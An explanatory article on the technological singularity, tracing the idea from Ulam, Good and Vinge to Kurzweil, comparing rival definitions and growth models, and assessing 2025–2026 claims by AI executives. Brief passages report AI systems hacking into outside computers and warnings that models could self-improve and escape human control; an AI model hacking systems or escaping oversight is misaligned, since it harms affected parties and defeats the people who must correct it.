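# The technological singularity: what the term means, and whether AI and mixed reality are leading to one

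## What is a technological singularity, and where does the term come from?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too quickly or too strangely for ordinary expectations to hold. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to do the intellectual work of improving machines, so progress is no longer limited by how fast people work. Mathematicians discussed versions of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its present name in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known book on it in 2005. Depending on the text, a singularity is runaway growth in machine intelligence, a limit to what people can foresee, or a transformation of human life.

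### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. An example is 1/(10 − t), where t stands for time. Its value is 0.1 when t is 0, 1 when t is 9, and 100 when t is 9.99. It has no value when t is 10, because that would mean dividing by zero. The singularity is a property of the equation. If an equation fitted to real data has a singularity in a certain year, it must stop describing the data before that year, and it doesn't show what happens instead.

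The other image comes from physics. In general relativity, a black hole has infinite density at its centre, which is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from which no light can reach an outside observer. The Long Now Foundation's account of how the metaphor came to be applied to human affairs quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down. Used this way, the metaphor is about being unable to know what comes next, and the speed of change hardly matters.

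Popular accounts combine the two images. Kevin Kelly's The Technium describes a curve of machine intelligence that seems to approach infinity, and then an impenetrable veil over whatever comes after. But either can occur without the other, since a quantity can approach infinity along a predictable curve, and a slow change can lead to an outcome nobody foresaw.

### Four shapes of growth

Writers on the singularity often say "exponential" when they just mean "very fast". Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth that follows a power law and reaches a mathematical singularity at a finite date. S-shaped growth begins like an exponential and flattens as it nears a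 ceiling.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. All four quantities start at 1 and roughly double in the first period. The S-shaped one has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic one is 10/(10 − t) raised to the seventh power.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 12.1 | 7.5 |
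| 4 | 5 | 16 | 35.7 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 128 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 610 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 4,572 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 78,125 | 72.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10,000,000 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no value | 91.2 |

Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth look alike at first because in each the amount added depends mainly on the amount already there. They differ by a correction that starts out small. On the S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, which is one per cent at the start. On the hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises with size and is a quarter higher at period 2 than at period 0. Someone whose measurements are off by a fifth could not tell the three apart at period 2, or the exponential from the S-curve even at period 4, but could easily distinguish all three by period 8.

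Only the hyperbolic column ends in a singularity. Each doubling there takes about nine per cent of the time that remains, so the first takes most of a period, those after period 9 take less than a tenth of one, and infinitely many fit into ten periods. The exponential column stays finite however far one extends it. Anybody arguing from a trend therefore has to establish its shape first. Muehlhauser (2012), writing about the prospect of an intelligence explosion, declined to assume that technological trends are exponential rather than S-curved.

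### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technological progress in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. Ulam wrote that this progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

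The sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation, though later writers tend to treat it as von Neumann's own. Ulam put quotation marks around the remark just before it, in which von Neumann worried that humanity might lose interest in abstract science, but not around this one, and he did not record which of them chose the word. In mathematics, a function with an "essential singularity" comes near every possible value arbitrarily close to that point, so no trend leads up to it, unlike a curve that shoots upwards. One sentence in an obituary is too little to tell whether Ulam had this technical sense in mind.

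The sentence does not mention thinking machines. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay from the same years, von Neumann (1955) saw the danger in technology outgrowing its surroundings, which he called "both undersized and underorganized". He argued that earlier industry had always had more territory and larger political units to expand into, and that this safety margin was gone. Looking about 25 years ahead, he was concerned with explosive power on a small globe with unstable states. Ulam praised his forecasts of the Second World War but added that von Neumann had wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately after it.

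### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of runaway machine intelligence has a separate origin. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in a 1959 report quoted in Stafforini's *Irving John Good*. He wrote that a sufficiently good machine could be set to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

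The version usually cited is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations omit this proviso, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*.

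Writers today call Good's machine a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans in practically all intellectual work. The loop he described is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more. For judging current events, the relevant meaning of "intelligence explosion" is a large acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

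Good did not say how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long each round of design would take. If each round brought a smaller gain and took longer than the last, his premises could all be true without an intelligence explosion, so he had not shown that one would "unquestionably" follow. He did not mention infinity or use the word "singularity".

Most of the paper is about the brain. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of human thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells might carry meaning. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. Nobody did. He was closer to right about the circuitry, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, though their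 builders did not derive them from a theory like his. The paper also contains hints of the other meanings of "singularity". Good declined to guess the principles on which machines would design their successors, and he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" with the mechanism. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he said that he first used the term on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote in the piece that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and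 that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole.

As part of his evidence in 1983, he complained that science-fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he said, they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that the world stayed intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up", together with their users; interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. The first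 three depended on computer hardware, and its steady improvement was his main reason for expecting such intelligence to emerge between 2005 and 2030.

Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations faster still would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals, and they would create yet more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge called this an exponential runaway. Intervals that keep shrinking suggest faster than exponential growth, but he offered no equation, and his argument does not depend on one.

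Vinge distinguished his idea from those of his predecessors. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, which without superhuman intellect would yield only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Good had foreseen runaway machine intelligence but still thought of the machine as a tool. Vinge replied that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things are completely unknowable beyond that point.

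How unknowable the future would be after a singularity depends on whether the new minds are weakly or strongly superhuman, a distinction Vinge drew in his 1993 essay. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs much faster. A strongly superhuman one differs in kind, and Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. Only strongly superhuman minds would make the future unknowable. People could not keep up with a human-like mind running a million times faster than theirs, but they would have some idea of what it wanted and why.

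Vinge also described how the singularity might never come. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, so computers might fall short by ten orders of magnitude. If this second minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate such complex design work. The result would be an S-curve, in the terms of the table, with powerful machines and a golden age but no further progress.

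He wrote at length about enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification, and thought it a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. The projects he described included chess teams of humans and computers, the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, direct connections to the brain, and interfaces that would free users from sitting in front of a computer. If mixed reality is relevant to the singularity, it is as a form of intelligence amplification. Mixed reality covers displays and sensors that combine digital objects with a person's physical surroundings, such as augmented reality glasses.

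### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil based his case for the singularity on trends. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, available on The Kurzweil Library's site, he wrote that the capacity of information technology was growing exponentially and had begun to reach the "knee of the curve", after which growth turns explosive. He expected growth to look vertical before the middle of the century, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves. The result would be a merger of human thinking with technology, whereas Good had expected machines to leave human intelligence behind. In a question-and-answer page for the book, Kurzweil also predicts tiny robots in the body and brain, greatly extended lives, and virtual reality that engages all the senses.

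The name fits Kurzweil's argument awkwardly, because he argues from growth curves but justifies the name by the limits of foresight. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, the Singularity is so called because a function, here the rate of progress, goes to infinity. Yet Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is an exponential trend, and an exponential never reaches infinity. He has conceded this from the start, as growth rates remain finite in his 2005 book. Replying to Kelly a year later in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) said that the metaphor is to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and not to a point of infinity. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, repeats that the word is a metaphor, for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change.

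The position of the "knee" in an exponential curve depends on where the graph ends, because the curve rises by the same proportion in every period. Plotted on ordinary axes up to period 10, the exponential column in the table seems flat until about period 6 or 7 and then turns upwards. Plotted up to period 20, it seems flat until about 16 or 17. This weakens the idea of a knee, and also the claim in the 2024 book, quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*, that humanity is "finally getting to the steep part" of a fifty-year-old trend.

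Kurzweil's shrinking intervals cause a similar problem. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes him to mean that progress doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on, and calls the result absurd. Those intervals add up to 28 years, so growth on that reading would be hyperbolic and end in a singularity. But plain exponential growth can also produce shrinking intervals if each covers a fixed amount of progress rather than a doubling. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Twenty years' worth of progress at the starting rate then takes about 12.5 years, the same amount again takes about 6.6, and the next takes about 4.5. These intervals keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so they don't lead to a final date. This arithmetic doesn't affect Bess's other objection, that exponential growth cannot be sustained in practice.

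Kurzweil also distinguishes the point when machines match people, which he expects by 2029, from the Singularity itself, which he expects by 2045. Casual usage treats them as one event. The earlier milestone resembles what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, although forecasters define AGI in different ways and their dates vary with the definition. The definition of AGI does not require progress to accelerate after it arrives. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil made the further claim that it would, each for a different reason.

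The three meanings of "singularity" also call for different evidence. Evidence for an intelligence explosion would be how much AI speeds up AI research. For a limit to foresight, it would be how accurately informed people can still predict what comes next, and for a transformation of society, how much work, wealth and daily life have changed. Someone could find evidence for one without finding it for the others, so each meaning has to be checked separately to see which, if any, fits what is now happening with AI and mixed reality.

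## Which definitions compete, and can they all be true?

The cautious versions of the main definitions can all be true together, but the strong versions can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superintelligence, argued this in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools and separated each school's cautious core claim from a strong claim that goes much further.

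### Three schools

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim adds that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which would let forecasters predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

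The event horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on them, which will make the future different in kind, not just add more gadgets. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as intelligent as the new ones could know what they would do, so the future beyond a "prediction horizon" is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky's example was the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could know only by being able to play at its level.

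Yudkowsky placed himself, with Good, in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The loop can involve people as well as machines, since people with brain implants might design better implants. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggered 0.9 others, a single one would lead to about ten in all before the process died out, and at 0.99 it would lead to about a hundred. Above one, nothing in the process itself stops it. Yudkowsky expected the process to reach superintelligence before it hit physical limits, and to run at the speed of transistors rather than nerve cells.

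### Where the strong claims collide

The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology lets people improve on human intelligence sooner. Better minds then speed up technology further, and the results are likely to be strange.

To show that the strong claims conflict, Yudkowsky imagined a forecaster extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099. If machines surpass human intelligence before then, the forecaster is claiming to know what minds smarter than any human will achieve, which the event horizon school says is impossible. The forecaster is also assuming that those minds will improve chips no faster than human engineers did, which contradicts the intelligence explosion.

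A forecast conflicts with the idea of a prediction horizon only if it describes what happens after machines overtake people. Someone can predict when that will happen and decline to say anything about the years after, as Vinge more or less did in 1993. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for machines that match people is compatible with a prediction horizon, but his account of life after 2045 is not.

The horizon and the explosion also conflict if "absolutely unpredictable" is meant literally, because saying that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves is a prediction about what they will do. Anyone who believes in the explosion therefore needs a weaker horizon, beyond which the details are unpredictable but some broad outcomes are not. For example, a poor chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can safely bet that it will win. The futurist David Wood makes a similar point in Transpolitica's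 *What is the Singularity?* with a nuclear bomb triggered by radioactive decay. We know the consequences will be devastating even though nobody can predict when the bomb will go off.

An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on smooth trends beforehand either, which is why Muehlhauser could defend the idea without assuming that Moore's law continues.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Three schools don't cover everything people have meant by the word. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. The three largest groups match Yudkowsky's, and Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. The other six are:

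- **Self-improving technology:** better tools speed up the making of better tools, whether or not the tools can think.
- **Emergence of superintelligence:** minds far beyond the human level come to exist, at whatever speed.
- **Phase transition:** life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans or AI succeed humanity.
- **Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings higher payoffs but also instability, until a crisis forces a change of course.
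- **Inflexion point:** growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- **Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find this plausible.

Some of these definitions exclude each other. If the singularity is an inflexion point, change slows after it, whereas Kurzweil's school expects change to keep accelerating. The inflexion point could already have passed. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit S-curves to the history of physics, which placed the midpoint in 1925. Yudkowsky dismisses the inflexion-point meaning in his MIRI post because he thinks nothing follows from it. He argues that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition.

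But superintelligence does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear" singularity in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises past it at a constant rate. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) makes the same point and adds that growth before the crossing could be even slower than linear.

Authors often combine meanings without saying so. Sandberg notes that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) began with one school's trend, the exponential improvement of computers. He used it to reach another school's threshold, creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, which he named as the essential change.

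Sandberg also asks whether a singularity is local or global, and whether it happens on the timescale of computers, human lives or history. Most people might miss a local one. One contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, collected by the economist Robin Hanson, imagined a fraction of humanity disappearing beyond view while the rest barely noticed.

### Growth without bound, and lives transformed

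Economists look for the singularity in economic output. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) uses the word for a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which economic growth accelerates sharply. In some of the models he reviews, invention brings more than proportional returns, and the growth rate rises without bound.

Economic growth can accelerate sharply without the growth rate becoming unbounded. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could raise economic growth towards the pace at which computing power accumulates, which it puts at 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the economy would double about every 2.6 years. That would be an enormous break with the past, but if the rate then stayed at 30 per cent, the economy would be growing exponentially at a bounded rate.

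The same paper says that output cannot physically reach infinity. In the 2020 finite-time model, the preferred definition is nevertheless infinity at a finite date, because it is the least ambiguous. Nothing that could happen in the world would satisfy that definition. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in machine intelligence.

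Other writers define the singularity as a social transition and judge it by how fast work, institutions and daily life change. Wood describes a weak form and a strong one. Singularity University, a teaching organisation, uses the word for the disruption of particular trades, as when digital photography displaced film. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil uses it for a change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life as a whole. Such a transition could feel gradual to those living through it, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman implies with the phrase "gentle singularity".

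A social transition could happen without superintelligence if merely competent AI spread quickly through offices and schools. A superintelligent system might also exist in one laboratory, at least for a while, without changing anyone else's work or laws.

### Wood's composite definition

Wood's own definition combines several of these ideas. He defines the Singularity as an unprecedented radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasting a decade at most, and with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. He considers all four parts important. His definition leaves out smooth, datable curves, and he argues that extrapolating from computer hardware is a poor way to date the event because transistor miniaturisation has slowed, software advances irregularly, and a single breakthrough can make much else possible,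 as neural networks did around 2012.

Combining definitions makes the claim more specific, but also more likely to be wrong. If superhuman AI arrived but society took forty years to change, the Singularity would have happened by several of Sandberg's definitions but not by Wood's. Wood doesn't always keep to his strict definition. He opens by describing the Singularity as the anticipated creation of AGI, which could happen without the other parts of that definition.

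### Three kinds of discontinuity

Wood's definition depends heavily on "discontinuity", as does another composite definition, in Eden's *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016). Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. Eden explains discontinuity both as a turning point in history and as an event horizon that people cannot see past. The word can mean three different things.

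A jump in level occurs when a quantity moves straight from one value to a much higher one. A break in the growth rate changes how fast the quantity rises, without a jump in its level. Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been growing by 3 per cent a year. If it jumps to 200 in the next year and then resumes its old growth, it reaches about 212 in the third year. If its growth rate instead changes to 30 per cent, it reaches only 130 in the first year but about 220 in the third, which is higher than in the first case, and the gap keeps widening after that.

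A break in predictability means that forecasting methods that used to work well stop working. This can happen without anything unusual in the curve and without a superhuman mind. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turn. For some settings the system becomes chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially and make forecasts useless beyond a certain point. Wood quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1873 used the term "singular points" for situations where an influence too small to notice determines a large outcome, such as when a spark sets a forest on fire.

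Writers about AI often use the word "takeoff" to describe the speed of change. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast. The researcher Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff", for example, ends in hyperbolic growth. According to the same page, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by people might produce large enough leaps without recursive self-improvement.

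People may also experience smooth exponential growth as a sudden break. Kurzweil gives the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. When it doubled three times, from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, it interested only a few thousand scientists. Ten years later the network again doubled three times, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and by then it was changing the world. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplication, but the last doubling added 40,000 nodes in the first period and 40 million in the second.

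Even steady progress can seem abrupt. Sandberg describes Yudkowsky's argument that people hardly notice differences between machines far below the human level. Suppose machine ability starts at zero and rises by one point a year, and nearly all people score between 95 and 100. For 95 years the machines seem hopeless, and five years later they have passed almost everyone. A feeling of sudden change is therefore weak evidence that progress has jumped or sped up.

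Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the new step need not matter more than earlier leaps in complexity. This is a judgement about importance, so someone could agree with him and still expect growth rates to change abruptly within a lifetime.

### What Kurzweil expected

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every period grows like this: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion. It doubles once in the first period, twice in the second and four times in the third. This growth is super-exponential, but the quantity is finite at every date, so Kurzweil did not predict a mathematical singularity, although people often read him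 that way.

Kurzweil derived this kind of growth in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a given sum buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W increases at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, so W grows exponentially. He next added N, the resources devoted to computing, and assumed that they also grow exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = kNW. The growth rate of W is now kN, which rises exponentially, so W grows doubly exponentially.

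As evidence, his 2001 essay says that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

The appendix also considers growth at a rate proportional to W raised to any power above 1, which would take W to infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil doubted this, because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because past trends seemed to him to match a double exponential. He preferred a formula in which growth depends on W × log W, reasoning that doubling the size of the Internet makes it more valuable to each user, but much less than twice as valuable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth of this kind does not reach infinity at any finite date.

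Sandberg found a weak point in the derivation. In the equations, N grows at a steady rate whatever happens to W. But Kurzweil explains the extra growth by saying that better computers attract more resources, which means that W should raise N. If N rose with any power of W, however small, the model would reach a mathematical singularity after all, though not if N rose only with the logarithm of W. Every such curve must fail eventually because matter and energy are finite, as Kurzweil points out, but that doesn't determine the shape of growth before then.

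Of the three kinds of discontinuity, Kurzweil accepted only a partial break in predictability. He expected no jump in level and no sudden break in the growth rate. In the 1980s he had found it difficult to see past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, but by 2001 he believed that humans could make meaningful statements about what would come after. His curve would still count as a singularity for an economist who requires only that growth rates rise without bound.

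### How to tell whether one has happened

Sandberg (2009) notes that historical trends bear on a singularity that grows out of a long-running process, but probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. In a later summary, *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) suggests watching for feedback loops with increasing returns and for progress towards minds that people can copy cheaply, such as AI or emulated brains. In the models he reviewed, either could lead to extremely rapid growth.

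Nordhaus wanted to track a set of economic tests for the singularity over time. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about his paper, the tests include whether productivity growth is speeding up and whether capital's share of income is approaching 100 per cent.

Few authors say how large or fast a change must be to qualify, so the thresholds in this table are partly a matter of judgement.

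| Definition | What would have to be observed | What would count against it | Could people recognise it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Doubling times that stay short or shrink across many technologies, and dated forecasts that come true | Doubling times that lengthen, or forecasts that miss by a wide margin | Yes, as a trend, but an S-curve looks the same early on |
| Prediction horizon | Informed forecasters lose their advantage over chance once superhuman minds exist | Forecasts about the years that follow stay as accurate as before | Only after a delay, because forecasts must first fall due |
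| Intelligence explosion | AI drives most AI research, and advances that used to take years take months | AI does most of the research, yet progress hardly speeds up | Yes for developers, probably later for outsiders |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Systems far surpass the best people in practically all intellectual work | People keep a lasting lead in important kinds of intellectual work | Mostly, though people may struggle to grade work better than their own |
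| Economic singularity | Growth rates of output and productivity keep rising | Growth stays steady or slows while AI spreads | Acceleration, yes, once the statistics arrive; growth "without bound", never, because every record is finite |
| Infinite progress | Nothing could show it, because no measurement can return infinity | Any physical limit on the quantity | No; people can only check how well the curve fits before the date |
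| Inflexion point | Growth peaks and then slows for good | Growth keeps accelerating | Only in retrospect |
| Social transition | Work, institutions and daily life change as much in a few years as they used to in a generation | Jobs, laws and habits change at their usual pace despite much better machines | Yes, though people would disagree about how much change is enough |
| Wood's composite | Superhuman AI sets off a radical break within about a decade, with outcomes nobody could foresee | Any of the four parts is missing | Not with confidence until the change has run its course |

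## Why do some say the singularity has begun, and why do others reject the word?

In 2025 and 2026, several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. Most of them seem to mean that AI is improving fast and has started to help build its successors. Some critics answer that the older definitions require much more, and others would drop the word.

### Altman's two declarations

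Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes ChatGPT, began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), published on 10 June, with the sentence "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge's school uses "event horizon" to mean a limit on what people can foresee. But Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and the rest of the essay supports that reading. Altman wrote that existing tools would help people create better AI systems, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded that this was less than an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy.

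His evidence was mostly about the use of AI. Hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT, AI agents had begun to write software, and scientists said that AI had made them two or three times more productive. He gave no measurement of how much AI research itself had sped up.

Altman expects this singularity to happen "bit by bit", along "one smooth curve" of exponential progress. That is close to Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's first sentence, because an exponential curve has no special point that anyone could have passed.

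A year later he dropped the qualifications. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He expected it to be "hugely positive" for the world. ABC News explained the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, but it quotes no definition from Altman. The Indian Express reported that he also said on the podcast that AI had advanced exponentially with no single tipping point. He supported his claim by contrasting the present with ten years earlier, when he and his colleagues talked about such things over lunch without taking them seriously.

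### Hassabis's foothills

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was more cautious. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he said on 19 May 2026 at Google's annual developer conference, as reported in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. According to Punto Informatico's *Di fronte alla singolarità* (2026), he said this in the last seconds of the keynote and presented it as something people would realise in hindsight.

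The word "foothills" suggests that the singularity is still ahead. Yet a few hours later Hassabis told Semafor that, on his interpretation, the singularity "means the era that we're in". He pointed to agents starting to work, coding starting to work properly, and faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. All of this could be true without an intelligence explosion, and if the singularity means the present era, it has begun almost by definition.

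La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* describes a stricter account he gave in an onstage conversation at the same conference. He said that full AGI was only a few years away and that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow it. This describes a prediction horizon that is still in the future. He did not expect superintelligence to arrive on a single day. He also proposed an "Einstein test", which would give a clear result, though for AGI rather than for a singularity. The test is to train a model only on what people knew in 1901 and see whether it can make the discoveries Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity.

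### Musk's welcome and LeCun's reply

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and also builds AI, has announced the singularity several times. On 23 February 2025 he said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" (quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). In January 2026 he said that humanity had entered it, and on 22 July, three days before Altman's podcast came out, he posted, "We are in the Singularity." According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems.

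Musk made his most specific claim on 22 November 2026, when he wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity. He was replying to a post about a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced the proof two days earlier and said he had found it together with the company's AI model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence in his post. Here the singularity means the emergence of superintelligence, at whatever speed. The proof was still unverified when the news site Common Dreams reported on it that month. Even a correct proof, found by a person and a machine together, would show great ability in one field, while superintelligence requires it in practically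 all intellectual work.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied the same day with examples from outside mathematics, which NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes in full. He wrote that there was still no "level-5" car, meaning one that drives itself in all conditions, even though companies like Musk's have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also wrote that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. LeCun had used the driving argument before, when Musk predicted that AI could be smarter than humans by 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reported at the time.

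LeCun's argument is about both breadth and how efficiently machines learn. Other users replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training before the first lesson, which weakens the comparison of hours. They also replied that self-driving cars with superhuman ability already carry paying passengers. This shows that the gap in driving has narrowed, though a car that drives well in some cities doesn't meet the level-5 standard. LeCun's examples are evidence against a claim of general superintelligence, but only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a system could in principle transform AI research without being able to drive or load a dishwasher.

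### Wang's warning and Huang's dismissal

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, avoided the word "singularity" when he reacted to the news about the Riemann hypothesis. According to Common Dreams, he wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. He warned that coming models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human abilities and escape human control. His warning is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than anything Musk posted, but it is a forecast about future models. Wang also rejected the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, unlike speakers who describe it as a fact to get used to.

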